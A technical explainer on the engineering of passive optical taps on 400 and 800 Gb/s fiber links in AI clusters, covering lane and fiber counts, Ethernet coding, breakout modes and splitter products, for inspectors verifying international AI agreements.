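# Passive optical taps on 400 and 800 Gb/s AI cluster links

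## Fiber links in AI clusters and why inspectors would tap them

A passive optical tap is an unpowered glass splitter that copies the signal in an optical fiber. Most of the light continues to the receiver at the far end of the link, and a small share leaves by another fiber, where someone else can read it. Manufacturers already sell these splitters in volume. In recent years, researchers who study international agreements on AI have proposed that inspectors fit taps to the fibers connecting the chips in an AI data center and use the copied traffic to check what the operator does with the chips.

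A tap necessarily weakens the signal it copies. The links covered here carry 400 or 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) in each direction, and their optical power budgets leave limited room for that loss. Most of the engineering questions about taps stem from this constraint.

### The path of a bit

The largest AI models need more memory and speed than any single chip has, so operators spread one training run over thousands of processors, which constantly exchange intermediate results. *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026) sorts the networks that carry these results by distance. Scale-up links run from millimeters to several meters inside a server or rack. Scale-out links connect racks through switches and run from 1 m to 2 km, or up to 10 km on a campus.

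During training, a chip computes gradients, which are corrections to a model's weights, and may send them to another rack. The data travels over the wiring of a circuit board to a network card. The card adds an address, divides the data into parallel streams called lanes, and sends them as electrical pulses to a transceiver, a plug-in module that converts between electricity and light. A fiber carries the light to another transceiver in the face of a switch. The switch reads the address and sends the data out of a different port, again as light, toward the next switch. Large clusters have two or three tiers of switches, so the data may change between electrical and optical form several times before it arrives. Each stretch of fiber between two transceivers is a separate link with its own supply of light, and a tap could go on any of them.

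Some of the hops are copper. In NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs (graphics processors, the most common AI chips) that work as one unit, the GPUs are connected to each other by electrical cables. The market research firm LightCounting counts 5,184 passive copper cables in a single rack. The links are well below 2 m long, according to *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026), because passive copper does not carry 200 Gb/s per lane much further. Each Blackwell GPU has 14.4 terabits per second (Tb/s) of capacity on copper, counting both directions. That is nine times the capacity of its network connection in the newer GB300 version of the rack, for which the parts list in NVIDIA's *Appendix B* gives each GPU one 800 Gb/s network card, or 1.6 Tb/s in both directions.

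Nobody can tap copper passively at these speeds. As little as one part in 30,000 of the transmitted power may reach the far end of a copper channel, and a receiver needs heavy digital processing to recover any bits from it (Cankaya, 2026, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*). A tap on copper therefore has to be a powered device that digitizes the signal. Cankaya considers two ways to build one. The maker of the switch chip could add an output that copies sampled traffic from inside the chip, or the maker of a retimer (a chip that cleans up and resends an electrical signal partway along a cable) could expose the retimer's internal copy of the data. Both need the vendor's cooperation and at least a year before manufacturing, and current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds at every hop.

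A passive optical tap cannot reach traffic that stays inside a copper-wired rack, and the groups of GPUs connected by copper are getting bigger, with a 576-GPU version planned by NVIDIA. Fiber links can also be hard to tap. Google connects more than 9,000 of its TPU chips in one pod with optics that send both directions down a single fiber at the same wavelength. Cankaya considers this arrangement particularly hard to tap, because separating the directions loses a good deal of light and Google's optical switches already use up much of the light the transceivers supply.

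### Two kinds of fiber

Multimode fiber has a core about 50 micrometers wide, broad enough for light to take many paths, or modes, at once. Light travels along these paths at different speeds, so a sharp pulse spreads out, and at high data rates the pulses start to overlap after a hundred meters or less. In exchange, the buyer can use a cheap laser, the VCSEL (vertical-cavity surface-emitting laser), which emits at a wavelength of 850 nanometers (nm) and which manufacturers can test while it is still on the wafer.

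Single-mode fiber has a core about 9 micrometers wide, so light can take only one path and this kind of spreading disappears. Single-mode links inside data centers mostly run at 1310 nm, use more expensive lasers, and cover 500 m or a few kilometers.

### Decibels, light levels and errors

Losses along a fiber multiply, and engineers use decibels (dB) to turn the multiplication into addition. The loss in dB is −10 log₁₀ of the fraction of power that gets through. If half the light survives, the loss is 3 dB. If a tenth survives, it is 10 dB. Suppose a fiber loses 1.5 dB and a connector loses 0.7 dB:

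1.5 dB + 0.7 dB = 2.2 dB, which means that 60 percent of the light arrives.

For an absolute power, engineers use dBm, decibels relative to one milliwatt (mW). One milliwatt is 0 dBm, two milliwatts are 3 dBm, and a tenth of a milliwatt is −10 dBm. A laser that launches 3 dBm into the same path delivers

3 dBm − 2.2 dB = 0.8 dBm, or about 1.2 mW.

The fiber accounts for very little of the loss at these distances. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* gives a loss of about 2.3 dB per kilometer for multimode fiber and less than 0.3 dB for single-mode, so 50 m of multimode fiber loses roughly 0.1 dB. Connectors and taps both add more loss than that.

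Older links used two levels of light, bright for a one and dim for a zero. Links at 400 and 800 Gb/s use PAM4 (four-level pulse amplitude modulation), in which each symbol takes one of four levels and so carries two bits. A lane that sends about 53 billion symbols a second moves about 106 Gb/s, of which 100 is payload. PAM4 needs more light than two-level signaling because its four levels have three gaps between them, and all three must fit into the range that a two-level signal uses for one.

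Optical modulation amplitude (OMA) measures that range as the difference in power between the highest and lowest levels. If the top level is 1.6 mW and the bottom level is 0.4 mW, the OMA is 1.2 mW and neighboring levels are 0.4 mW apart. A splitter that diverts a tenth of the light lowers every level by a tenth and shrinks the gaps to 0.36 mW. The electrical noise in the receiver stays the same, so the receiver misreads one level as its neighbor more often.

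Some of these errors occur even on a healthy PAM4 link, and forward error correction (FEC) repairs them. The transmitter adds check symbols to each block of data, and the receiver uses them to fix up to a fixed number of errors per block. A block with more errors than that is lost. Engineers watch the pre-FEC bit error rate, the share of bits that are wrong before correction, because it can rise a long way before any user of the network notices.

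### What SR8, SR4, DR4 and DR8 mean

The letters in a transceiver's name give the reach and the digit gives the number of lanes. SR stands for short reach, on multimode fiber. DR stands for data center reach, on single-mode fiber. NVIDIA's *Transceivers and Fiber Details* lists the versions common in AI clusters, and NVIDIA's *Validated and Supported Cables and Modules* gives the wavelengths:

| Name | Data rate | Fiber | Wavelength | Maximum reach |
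|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR4 | 400 Gb/s | Multimode | 850 nm | 50 m |
| SR8 (two SR4 ports in one module) | 800 Gb/s | Multimode | 850 nm | 50 m |
| DR4 | 400 Gb/s | Single-mode | 1310 nm | 100 or 500 m |
| DR8 (two DR4 ports in one module) | 800 Gb/s | Single-mode | 1310 nm | 100 or 500 m |

The name SR8 on a datasheet can mislead readers because it also refers to an older standard with the same number of lanes but a different speed. The older standard runs at 400 Gb/s, with eight lanes of 50 Gb/s each, and is rated for 100 m on good multimode fiber. Another type, FR4, reaches 2 km on single-mode fiber by sending four wavelengths down one fiber in each direction.

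NVIDIA's own designs have kept multimode fiber longer than talk of an industry-wide move away from it would suggest. *Major Components* for the H100 cluster specifies multimode fiber for all networking, and *Major Components* for the B200 cluster uses the same wording. For the 2025 B300 generation, *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* still lists multimode cable for the compute nodes. The GB300 parts list, the most detailed of these documents, includes 2,304 twin-port multimode modules for the compute network in its largest version, which has eight racks and 576 GPUs. It also includes 32 twin-port single-mode DR4 modules, all for storage, customer and management connections.

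The network cards do not require this choice. A Cisco design uses NVIDIA's ConnectX-8, the same card as in the GB300 list, and connects it to the switches with 800 Gb/s DR8 modules and single-mode cable. Meta adopted single-mode fiber earlier. *RoCE network distributed AI training at scale* (2024) describes a Meta cluster in which copper runs from the GPUs to the switch in each rack, and single-mode fiber with 400 Gb/s modules runs from there to the next tier. A year later, Meta's *OCP Summit 2025 The Open Future of Networking Hardware for AI* (2025) announced DR4 modules for the network cards themselves, with twin-port DR4 at the switch, alongside FR4 modules that Meta had already deployed widely. Where Meta uses these DR4 modules, the first link out of the server is single-mode fiber, and a passive tap could go on it.

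In 2025 and 2026, an inspector could find either multimode or single-mode fiber on a compute network, depending on who designed the cluster. Clusters seem to be moving toward single-mode. Multimode is close to its limit at 224 Gb/s per lane, and Cankaya reports that standards bodies are focusing their 1.6 Tb/s work on single-mode. Cankaya judges passive splitting for a tap much harder on multimode links, which have less light to spare and no suitable amplifier at 850 nm. Changing a link from multimode (SR) to single-mode (DR) requires new fiber as well as new plug-in modules.

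### What inspectors want from a tap

States that agree to limit some uses of AI will want evidence that the others comply. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that an inspector has to check both that large numbers of AI chips are used as declared and that there are no large undeclared uses. They propose six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features inside the chips, three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services), and two attach separate devices to the chips (analog sensors, such as power meters, and network taps).

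The tap layer consists of devices, vetted by both sides, that record a random sample of the data moving between servers or racks. The inspector then compares the sample with what the declared work should have produced. This approach is attractive because nobody has to trust or replace the AI chips. Hardware security in those chips has a mixed record, and changing it would mean changing millions of expensive parts, whereas an inspector could add some kinds of tap to an existing data center. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reaches a compatible conclusion, that rules on data center computing are not verifiable today but could become so within a few years if states install narrow-purpose verification hardware and build a data center that both sides have checked.

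Baker and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but those connections are proprietary and carry terabytes per second. Taps between servers or racks would handle roughly 100 gigabytes per second on more open equipment, but they would capture less of the communication and may end up supplementing re-runs of parts of the declared work. Even at that rate, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in seconds. Encrypted traffic is useless to the inspector unless the operator shares the keys. No one has yet worked out how to show from the captured data that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else.

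Cankaya's research note considers where an inspector should tap the links in a data center run by a host (the note calls them the verifier and the prover). One option is the edge, where traffic passes between the data center and the outside world. Every request the host sends to the machines and every result it takes away must cross there, and the volume is small. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 GPUs serving a chatbot produces 385,000 tokens (word fragments) a second at about 250 bytes each, including packaging, for a total of 0.77 Gb/s.

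Inspectors could also tap the compute network among the chips. A similar unit might have 204.8 Tb/s of capacity on its links to other units. That is hundreds of thousands of times the earlier traffic estimate, though the ratio is only rough because it compares installed capacity with estimated actual traffic. The storage network falls between these two extremes, and taps there would show which models and data sets the chips load.

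The edge is much easier to monitor than the compute network, but the limits of edge monitoring are part of the reason to tap the compute network as well. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes an edge device that sends the inspector only hashes, short fingerprints of the traffic that do not disclose its content. The host must later produce matching data when challenged. This makes it hard to carry the results of undeclared work out of the building, but it does not directly stop the work. Taps on the compute network would capture the work in progress: gradients, activations and the other large arrays of numbers (tensors) that chips exchange as they compute. These arrays are close to unique, so the inspector can re-run a declared computation and check whether it yields the captured values.

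Sampling makes the volume of data manageable. In the research note, Cankaya proposes putting a passive splitter on every link between units and using an optical switch to select one link at a time, at random, for recording, so the host cannot predict which tensor the inspector will record. A sample of 0.01 percent comes to about 20 Gb/s, which a single processor can handle. Cankaya estimates that tapping the optical levels of the compute network would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the data center's cost.

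This is still a second line of defense, and Cankaya treats it as one. Inspectors can learn little from a captured tensor until the host supplies a record of which job and step it came from. As copper racks grow, optical taps can also reach less of the exchange, so Cankaya expects edge and storage taps to matter relatively more.

### Passive and active taps

An active tap turns the incoming signal into electrical data, copies it, and sends a fresh signal onward. It can restore a weak signal to full strength, change the timing of packets and rewrite their headers. For those reasons Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, prefers it at the edge, where a little delay does no harm next to the 10 to 100 milliseconds a chatbot takes to produce each token. On the compute network, thousands of chips wait on each other's results, so the delay from an active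 tap slows the whole job, and each powered box in the path is one more thing that can fail. A passive tap has no electronics in the path and adds practically no delay, though it cannot replace the light it takes. It is also easier for two parties who distrust each other to accept, because the simplest kind Cankaya describes is just two fibers with their cores fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope.

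Any passive tap on a 400 or 800 Gb/s link must then pass two tests. The live leg, the output that continues to the link's own receiver, must keep enough light for the host's network to run as reliably as before. The monitor leg, the output that goes to the inspector, must carry enough light for a receiver to recover the data. The splitter divides the same incoming light between the two legs, so giving more to one leaves less for the other. Cankaya lists whether a real link can pass both tests as an unresolved question.

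## Lanes, fibers and breakout cables on each port

To copy everything on a 400 or 800 Gb/s link, an inspector has to split every fiber that carries part of it. The fiber count is easy to get wrong because "eight" can refer to lanes or fibers. Each lane uses one fiber in each direction, so an eight-lane port uses 16 fibers, and a cable with eight working fibers serves a four-lane port.

### Lanes, fibers and connectors

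Parallel fibers end in an MPO (multi-fiber push-on) connector, a small plug that holds a row of fiber ends side by side. Many datasheets use the name MTP, which is one manufacturer's brand of MPO. An MPO-16 connector has 16 positions, and an eight-lane port uses all of them. An MPO-12 connector has 12 positions, but a four-lane port uses only the outer eight and leaves the middle four dark. The switch maker Arista gives these figures for its modules:

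| Port | Lanes in each direction | Rate per lane | Working fibers | Connector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s SR8 (older type) | 8 | 50 Gb/s | 16 | One MPO-16 |
| 400 Gb/s SR4 or DR4 | 4 | 100 Gb/s | 8 | One MPO-12 |
| 800 Gb/s SR8 or DR8 | 8 | 100 Gb/s | 16 | One MPO-16 |
| 800 Gb/s twin-port, 2xSR4 or 2xDR4 | 8 (4 per connector) | 100 Gb/s | 16 (8 per connector) | Two MPO-12 |
| 400 Gb/s FR4 | 4 (as wavelengths) | 100 Gb/s | 2 | Duplex LC |

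Vendors' labels vary, but the lane and fiber counts stay the same. For example, Arista uses VSR for its 50 m multimode modules and XDR for single-mode modules that reach 2 km.

A 400 Gb/s link may use 16, 8 or 2 fibers, and links with the same name may use different numbers of cables. Cisco (2026) sells its 800 Gb/s DR8 module in one version with a single MPO-16 connector and another with two MPO-12 connectors, and both can run the same 800 Gb/s link. In the two-connector version, each cable carries half of the link's lanes.

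### Splitters and receivers for 512 links

A splitter works on one fiber, so a link needs as many splitters as it has working fibers. The diverted light then needs receivers. An inspector could use ordinary transceivers and leave their transmitters idle, but a four-lane transceiver has only four receivers, which is enough for one direction of a four-lane link. Reading both directions takes two transceivers. For an example pod of 512 links, the totals are:

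| Link | Splitters per link | Monitor transceivers per link | Splitters for 512 links | Monitor transceivers for 512 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s SR8 | 16 | 2 | 8,192 | 1,024 |
| 400 Gb/s SR4 or DR4 | 8 | 2 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| 800 Gb/s SR8 or DR8 | 16 | 2 | 8,192 | 1,024 |
| 400 Gb/s FR4 | 2 | 2 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

FR4 needs few splitters because one splitter copies all four wavelengths on a fiber. A twin-port module counts as two 400 Gb/s links, so 512 twin-port switch ports make 1,024 links and again need 8,192 splitters.

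The inspector needs all 1,024 transceivers only if every link is read at once. Sampling one link at a time, as Cankaya proposes, would require far fewer, but every fiber would still need its own splitter.

The splitters take up a modest amount of space. Profitap's *MTP Fiber TAP* (2025) describes a panel that serves eight 400 Gb/s SR8 links through 24 connectors. Each link uses three, one for each end of the host's link and one for the inspector. The panel is a third of a rack unit (1.75 inches) high, so 512 links need 64 panels and about 21 rack units, roughly half of a full-height rack. Cubro (2024) fits four SR8 links into the same height, so 512 links would fill a whole rack.

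### How Ethernet deals data over the lanes

No single fiber of a parallel link carries whole packets. In Cubro's *MTP/MPO TAP* (2022), a data sheet for taps on older 40 and 100 Gb/s links, the manufacturer explains that the port divides each packet over four lanes and sends the parts in parallel. At 400 Gb/s, Ethernet deals out the data 10 bits at a time. Gustlin (2018), in *A Deep Dive into the 802.3bs 200GBASE-R and 400GBASE-R PCS/PMA*, sets out what the transmitter does:

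1. It cuts the data into pieces of 64 bits and adds a 2-bit header to each. It then repacks every four pieces into a block of 257 bits, which leaves more room for error correction.
2. It scrambles the blocks with a fixed, public formula. This breaks up long runs of identical bits, so the signal changes often enough for the receiver to keep time. The formula has no secret key, so scrambling is not encryption.
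3. It inserts alignment markers, known patterns that will identify the separate streams at the far end. They recur every 163,840 blocks, or about 9,500 times a second.
4. It cuts the result into symbols of 10 bits and deals them alternately to two encoders. Each encoder takes 514 symbols and adds 30 check symbols to make a codeword of 544. The receiver can repair up to 15 wrong symbols in a codeword.
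5. It deals the symbols of the two codewords over 16 streams. Engineers call these streams PCS lanes, after the physical coding sublayer, the part of the port that does this work.
6. It merges the PCS lanes, bit by bit, onto the port's physical lanes. Each fiber of a 400 Gb/s SR8 link carries two PCS lanes, and each fiber of an SR4 or DR4 link carries four.

Even the smallest Ethernet packet, at 64 bytes, fills about 51 symbols, so every one of the 16 PCS lanes carries some of it.

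The receiver reverses the process. It has to find the markers on all the PCS lanes before it can put the lanes in order, and it has to do both before it can repair any errors. IEEE's draft *Physical Coding Sublayer (PCS) for 64B/66B, type 200GBASE-R and 400GBASE-R* (2017) describes this sequence.

Ethernet at 800 Gb/s reuses most of this design. The Ethernet Technology Consortium's *800G Specification* (2020) built it from two parallel 400 Gb/s coders, with 32 PCS lanes in total. Shrikhande, Opsasnick and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement to the IEEE in *800GbE PCS/FEC/PMA Baseline Proposal for PHYs using 8 x 100G PMD lanes* (2022). The transmitter sends 66-bit blocks alternately to two flows, and each flow makes its own pair of codewords. Each fiber then carries four PCS lanes, two from each flow, so every fiber carries equal shares of all four codewords. A version of the proposal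 from three months earlier had allowed any four PCS lanes to share a fiber. According to AMD's *SerDes Data* (2025), Clause 173 of the published standard, IEEE 802.3df-2024, sets the interleaving.

### What an inspector loses with one missing fiber

Suppose an inspector taps seven of the eight fibers that carry one direction of a 400 Gb/s SR8 link. The missing fiber carries two of the 16 PCS lanes:

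544 symbols ÷ 16 PCS lanes = 34 symbols of each codeword per PCS lane

34 symbols × 2 PCS lanes = 68 missing symbols in each codeword

The code can repair 15 symbols per codeword when it doesn't know which ones are wrong. The inspector knows which symbols are missing, which raises the limit to 30, because a Reed-Solomon code (the kind Ethernet uses) can fill in as many known gaps as it has check symbols. That is still less than half of what the inspector needs. A better decoder would not solve the problem, because the seven fibers deliver only 476 symbols of each codeword and the original message had 514.

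One missing fiber on an 800 Gb/s SR8 or DR8 link also removes 68 symbols from each of the four codewords. On a 400 Gb/s SR4 or DR4 link, one missing fiber removes a quarter of each codeword, or 136 symbols.

A commercial receiver would produce nothing at all from the seven fibers. It would wait for markers on the missing PCS lanes and report that the link was down. An inspector with custom hardware could do somewhat better. The encoder adds its check symbols after the message and leaves the message itself unchanged, so the symbols on the seven fibers are still scrambled data. To recover one data bit, a receiver combines three scrambled bits:

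data bit *n* = scrambled bit *n* + scrambled bit *n*−39 + scrambled bit *n*−58 (modulo 2)

Each missing bit therefore spoils up to three data bits. The missing fiber removes 20 of every 160 bits in the stream, and the scrambler spreads the damage to as many as 60. About five-eighths of the data survives, in fragments of roughly ten bytes at most, with any transmission errors uncorrected. The inspector could not read packets from these fragments, but could in principle check them against the host's declared packets if the inspector already held those. Nobody seems to have built equipment to do this.

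An inspector learns much less from a single fiber of an eight-lane link. The three scrambled bits in the formula always fall in three different PCS lanes, and the fiber carries only two lanes from each scrambled stream. The inspector therefore cannot recover even one data bit without outside knowledge of the traffic, but can still tell that the link is lit, how strong the light is, and which alignment markers the port sends.

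Tapping only half the fibers is useful only if they are all the fibers in one direction. The two directions of a link have separate codewords, so an inspector can then read everything sent in the tapped direction. This halves the number of splitters but misses the return traffic.

### InfiniBand

Many NVIDIA clusters use InfiniBand, a different network standard, for the links among their GPUs. Its 400 Gb/s generation, NDR, also has four lanes of 100 Gb/s and uses Reed-Solomon codes. NADDOD's *Forward Error Correction FEC Enhances InfiniBand Network Performance* compares the 544-symbol code with a shorter one that has 272 symbols, 257 of them data. The shorter code adds less delay, but its 15 check symbols can repair only seven errors. NVIDIA's link configuration tool offers standard and low-latency Reed-Solomon codes, and interleaved versions of both.

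NVIDIA does not appear to publish the order in which NDR distributes symbols across its four lanes, so the exact Ethernet counts may not apply to NDR. If NDR spreads each codeword evenly, one missing fiber removes 136 symbols of the longer code or 68 of the shorter one, and error correction cannot recover either loss. If NDR instead keeps each codeword on one lane, an inspector could correct errors on the three remaining fibers but would still lack a quarter of the data. Either way, it is safest to assume that an inspector has to tap all four fibers in a given direction.

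Another difference with InfiniBand is physical layer retransmission, in which the sender repeats data that arrived damaged. A newer version of the NVIDIA tool reports these retransmissions. The host's receiver can request a repeat, but a receiver behind a tap cannot, so the inspector loses any block that is damaged only on the monitor leg.

### Breakout

Breakout means using the lanes of one port as several independent, slower links. Operators do this to connect a fast switch port to slower equipment, or to reach more machines from one switch. Each of the slower links has its own codewords and its own markers. The number of fibers an inspector needs in order to read a link therefore depends on how the operator has divided the port:

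| Mode of an 800 Gb/s port | Independent links | Fiber pairs per link | Share of a codeword on each fiber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 800 Gb/s | 1 | 8 | 68 of 544 symbols |
| 2 × 400 Gb/s | 2 | 4 | 136 of 544 symbols |
| 4 × 200 Gb/s | 4 | 2 | 272 of 544 symbols |
| 8 × 100 Gb/s | 8 | 1 | All 544 symbols |

In all four modes, every lane runs at 100 Gb/s with four light levels, so a power meter on one fiber could not tell the modes apart.

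By default, Arista's twin-port modules run as two 400 Gb/s links, which requires no special cable. Lanes 1 to 4 leave through one MPO-12 connector and lanes 5 to 8 through the other, and each group of four is a complete link. An inspector who taps only one of the two cables can read everything on that link. But a Cisco DR8 port with two connectors may be running as a single 800 Gb/s link. In that case, a tap on one cable misses 272 of the 544 symbols in every codeword, and the inspector can't read any packets.

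A cable map settles some of these cases. If the two cables lead to different machines, they must be separate links. If both lead to the same module, the port could be in either mode, and the inspector needs the port's configuration to tell which.

**Eight 100 Gb/s links.** Each fiber pair carries a complete link to a separate 100 Gb/s transceiver, so two splitters, one for each direction, are enough to read the whole link. If one splitter is missing, the inspector loses only one direction of that link. Arista notes that multimode transceivers for 100 Gb/s on one lane are not widely available, so an inspector is more likely to find this arrangement on single-mode fiber.

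FR4 modules are an exception to the rule that each 100 Gb/s link has its own fiber pair. An operator can also divide a twin-port FR4 module into eight 100 Gb/s links, but these share two fiber pairs, with four links on different wavelengths in each pair. One splitter therefore copies four links at once, and the inspector has to separate the wavelengths before reading any of them.

**A switch port split between two network cards.** Here the cable itself divides. NVIDIA sells a single-mode splitter cable with one eight-fiber connector at the switch end and two tails. In this table, the positions are those in each 12-position connector:

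| Switch end | Direction | Network card end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Switch to card | First tail, 12 and 11 |
| 3 and 4 | Switch to card | Second tail, 12 and 11 |
| 9 and 10 | Card to switch | Second tail, 2 and 1 |
| 11 and 12 | Card to switch | First tail, 2 and 1 |

Each card gets two lanes in each direction, or 200 Gb/s. Arista describes the same arrangement for its 800 Gb/s ports, where four-lane modules in the network cards run at half their rate. An inspector who looked only at the label on the card's module would expect eight working fibers, but there are only four.

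Fiber count is an even less reliable guide to speed on newer equipment. NVIDIA's next InfiniBand generation runs each lane at 200 Gb/s, according to its *800Gbps XDR (200G-PAM4) Transceivers, Copper Cables, and Fiber Parts List*. Two such lanes make a 400 Gb/s link, so a link with four working fibers could run at 200 or 400 Gb/s.

An inspector therefore needs both the cable map, which shows where every fiber goes, and a record of each port's configuration, which shows which fibers belong together. The configuration is less permanent than the cabling. On Arista's switches, the operator can change a port's mode with a short command, without touching a cable, so the inspector needs a dated configuration record from when the traffic was captured.

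The inspector can check part of this record against the light in the fiber. Shrikhande and colleagues inverted some bits of the alignment markers for 800 Gb/s Ethernet so that an 800 Gb/s port could not lock onto a 400 Gb/s port by mistake. As a side effect, the inspector can tell an 800 Gb/s Ethernet link from a 400 Gb/s one by tapping a single fiber, even without being able to read its data.

### Tapping before or after the cable divides

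An inspector can tap a breakout cable at the switch end, before it divides, or at the network cards, after it divides. The cable has eight working fibers in total at either place, so tapping it takes eight optical splitters either way.

At the switch end, one eight-fiber tap covers both cards. The tap sits between the switch's module and the splitter cable, with a short extra cable to join them. The tap's monitor connector carries the traffic of both links, so the inspector has to sort the fibers using the same map as the host's cable. The inspector's receiver also has to run in the same mode as the host's port. A receiver set up for one 400 Gb/s link cannot decode two 200 Gb/s links, even with light on every lane.

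If the taps are placed at the cards, each tail needs its own. Half the splitters in an ordinary eight-fiber tap would then be idle, and a pod with 512 cards would need 512 taps instead of 256. However, each monitor connector carries one link to one known machine, and someone who disturbs a tap while working on it interrupts only one card instead of two. An inspector can also tap one card without tapping the other.

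If the inspector wants to tap every link in a pod, the switch end looks better because it needs half as many taps, in fewer places. If the operator later replaces the splitter cable with an ordinary cable and runs a single 400 Gb/s link, the tap at the switch still covers every fiber, though the inspector has to regroup the receivers.

The difference is larger with eight 100 Gb/s links. One 16-fiber tap or two eight-fiber taps can cover all eight links before the cable divides. After it divides, the inspector needs eight two-fiber taps, though these are the simplest and most common kind.

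### Fiber order, polarity and end faces

A tap sits between two cables that replace the original one, and each fiber must still arrive at the correct position in the connector. Juniper Networks' *Connector Types* shows the order for 800 Gb/s modules. In an MPO-16 connector, transmit lanes 1 to 8 run from the left, followed by receive lanes 8 to 1, so lane 1 is at both outer edges. A pair of MPO-12 connectors repeats the pattern, with lanes 1 to 4 in one and 5 to 8 in the other.

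The standard cable reverses the row of fibers, so that position 1 at one end meets position 12 at the other, because a straight cable would connect a transmitter to a transmitter. Installers call this Type B polarity. A tap puts two cables in the path, and if both reverse the row, the reversals cancel out. The path between the transceivers needs an odd number of reversals, so either the tap must also reverse the row or one of the two cables must be straight.

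Every fiber in the monitor connector carries light out to the inspector. An ordinary transceiver receives light on only half of its connector and sends light from the other half. The inspector therefore needs a cable that connects the fibers for one direction to the receive half of one transceiver, and the fibers for the other direction to the receive half of a second.

The fibers within each direction of an Ethernet link can be in any order, because the receiver identifies each PCS lane by its markers and puts the lanes back in sequence. Shrikhande and colleagues specify that any outgoing lane may connect to any incoming lane. Fiber order does matter on a port in breakout mode, since neighboring fibers may belong to different links.

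MPO connectors also have a gender, with two metal pins on one side and matching holes on the other. All of Cisco's 800 Gb/s modules with MPO connectors have pins and accept only cables without them. NVIDIA's splitter cable has no pins at any of its three ends. A tap with pins on its network connectors, such as one that Fiberworks sells, therefore accepts the same cables as the host's transceivers.

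The fiber ends must also match, because an angled end does not mate properly with a flat one. Manufacturers polish ends at an angle to reduce the light reflected back toward the laser. Multimode SR4 links at 40, 100 and 200 Gb/s use flat MPO-12 connectors, while Arista's 400 and 800 Gb/s multimode modules require angled connectors of the same size. A multimode tap from an older 100 Gb/s network may therefore have the wrong ends even if it has the right number of fibers. Single-mode MPO connectors on Arista's modules are all angled, and the two-fiber LC connectors on its FR4 modules are flat.

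### Skew between lanes

Light arrives on the lanes at different times, a difference called skew, because the fibers differ slightly in length and in how they bend. The receiver stores data from the early lanes until the late ones arrive, but its memory is limited. Welch's *Baseline Proposals for 800GE Over Eight Fiber Pairs for 500m and 2km* lists a limit of 80 nanoseconds for skew in the fiber and 180 nanoseconds in total at the point where the receiver realigns the lanes.

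The skew between fibers in a single cable is far below the limit. Welch gives about 3 picoseconds of skew per meter for unbent ribbon fiber, or 1.5 nanoseconds over 500 m. Sharp bends can raise this to about 45 picoseconds per meter, but only over short stretches. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a meter of fiber, so 80 nanoseconds corresponds to a length difference of about 16 m. Splitters whose fiber tails differ in length by a few centimeters add a fraction of a nanosecond.

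Skew needs more attention when one 800 Gb/s link runs over two cables. A tap and a 5 m extension on only one of them would delay half the lanes by 25 nanoseconds, nearly a third of the allowance. The Ethernet Technology Consortium's specification, as quoted by The FPS Review, allows two 400 Gb/s DR4 modules to form one 800 Gb/s port as long as skew stays within limits. An installer can avoid the problem by adding the same length to both cables. Skew also matters on the monitor leg if the two halves of the link reach the inspector's receiver over separate cables.

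### Taps on the market

Several manufacturers sell taps with the right connectors for 400 Gb/s links. Profitap and Cubro make multimode taps with MPO-16 connectors for 400 Gb/s SR8. Garland Technology's *Passive Fiber Network TAPs* also lists an MPO-16 multimode tap, and single-mode MPO-12 taps for 100 and 400 Gb/s. Fiberworks puts eight single-mode taps of eight fibers each into one rack unit. Eaton's *Fiber TAP Cassette* is a small eight-fiber multimode unit with a stated speed of up to 400 Gb/s.

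Fewer products mention breakout. NEOX Networks' *OM5 Fiber Network TAP*, a multimode unit for speeds up to 400 Gb/s, lists support for breakout mode. Profitap's *8-Link MTP Fiber TAP* accepts cables that fan out from one MTP connector to several LC connectors. In practice, breakout support is mostly a matter of cables and labels, because a tap with one splitter per fiber should work in any breakout mode. Each splitter works independently, however the port groups its lanes.

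No manufacturer seems to sell a passive tap rated for 800 Gb/s. Garland comes closest, with 800G in the heading of its product page, but none of the models listed there has a stated speed above 400 Gb/s.

The missing label matters less than it might appear, because a glass splitter copies light at any signaling rate. A multimode MPO-16 tap for 400 Gb/s SR8 has 16 fibers, the same number as an 800 Gb/s SR8 link, and two eight-fiber taps match the two connectors of a twin-port module. A tap that fits the connectors may still divert more light than an 800 Gb/s link can spare.

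On single-mode fiber, existing taps suit twin-port DR4 modules best, with one eight-fiber tap for each connector. The MPO-16 taps from Cubro, Profitap and Garland are all multimode. So for a DR8 port with a single MPO-16 connector, an inspector would probably have to order a custom 16-fiber tap, or use conversion cables to split the link across two eight-fiber taps and rejoin it afterward.

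## Split ratios and what a splitter costs each side

A tap's label lists the live leg's share of the light first, so a 70/30 tap nominally sends 70 percent to the host's receiver and 30 percent to the inspector. Both legs actually receive less, because every splitter loses some light. On multimode fiber, the ratio can also change with the laser.

### How splitters divide light

A manufacturer makes a fused coupler by laying two fibers side by side, melting them together and stretching the joint. Stretching thins the cores until they no longer hold all the light, and some of it crosses into the neighboring fiber. The manufacturer can watch both outputs while stretching and stop at the desired ratio. Datasheets often call this type FBT, for fused biconical taper. The ratio varies with wavelength, and Go!Foton's *Single Window Fused Tap Coupler* (2024) rates its single-mode couplers only within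 40 nm of the design wavelength.

A thin-film splitter works more like a partly silvered mirror. A small lens turns the light from the incoming fiber into a parallel beam, which strikes a coated piece of glass. The coating reflects a fixed share of the light and lets the rest through, and two fibers collect the resulting beams. In a 90/10 splitter, the 90% share passes through the coating and the 10% share reflects off it.

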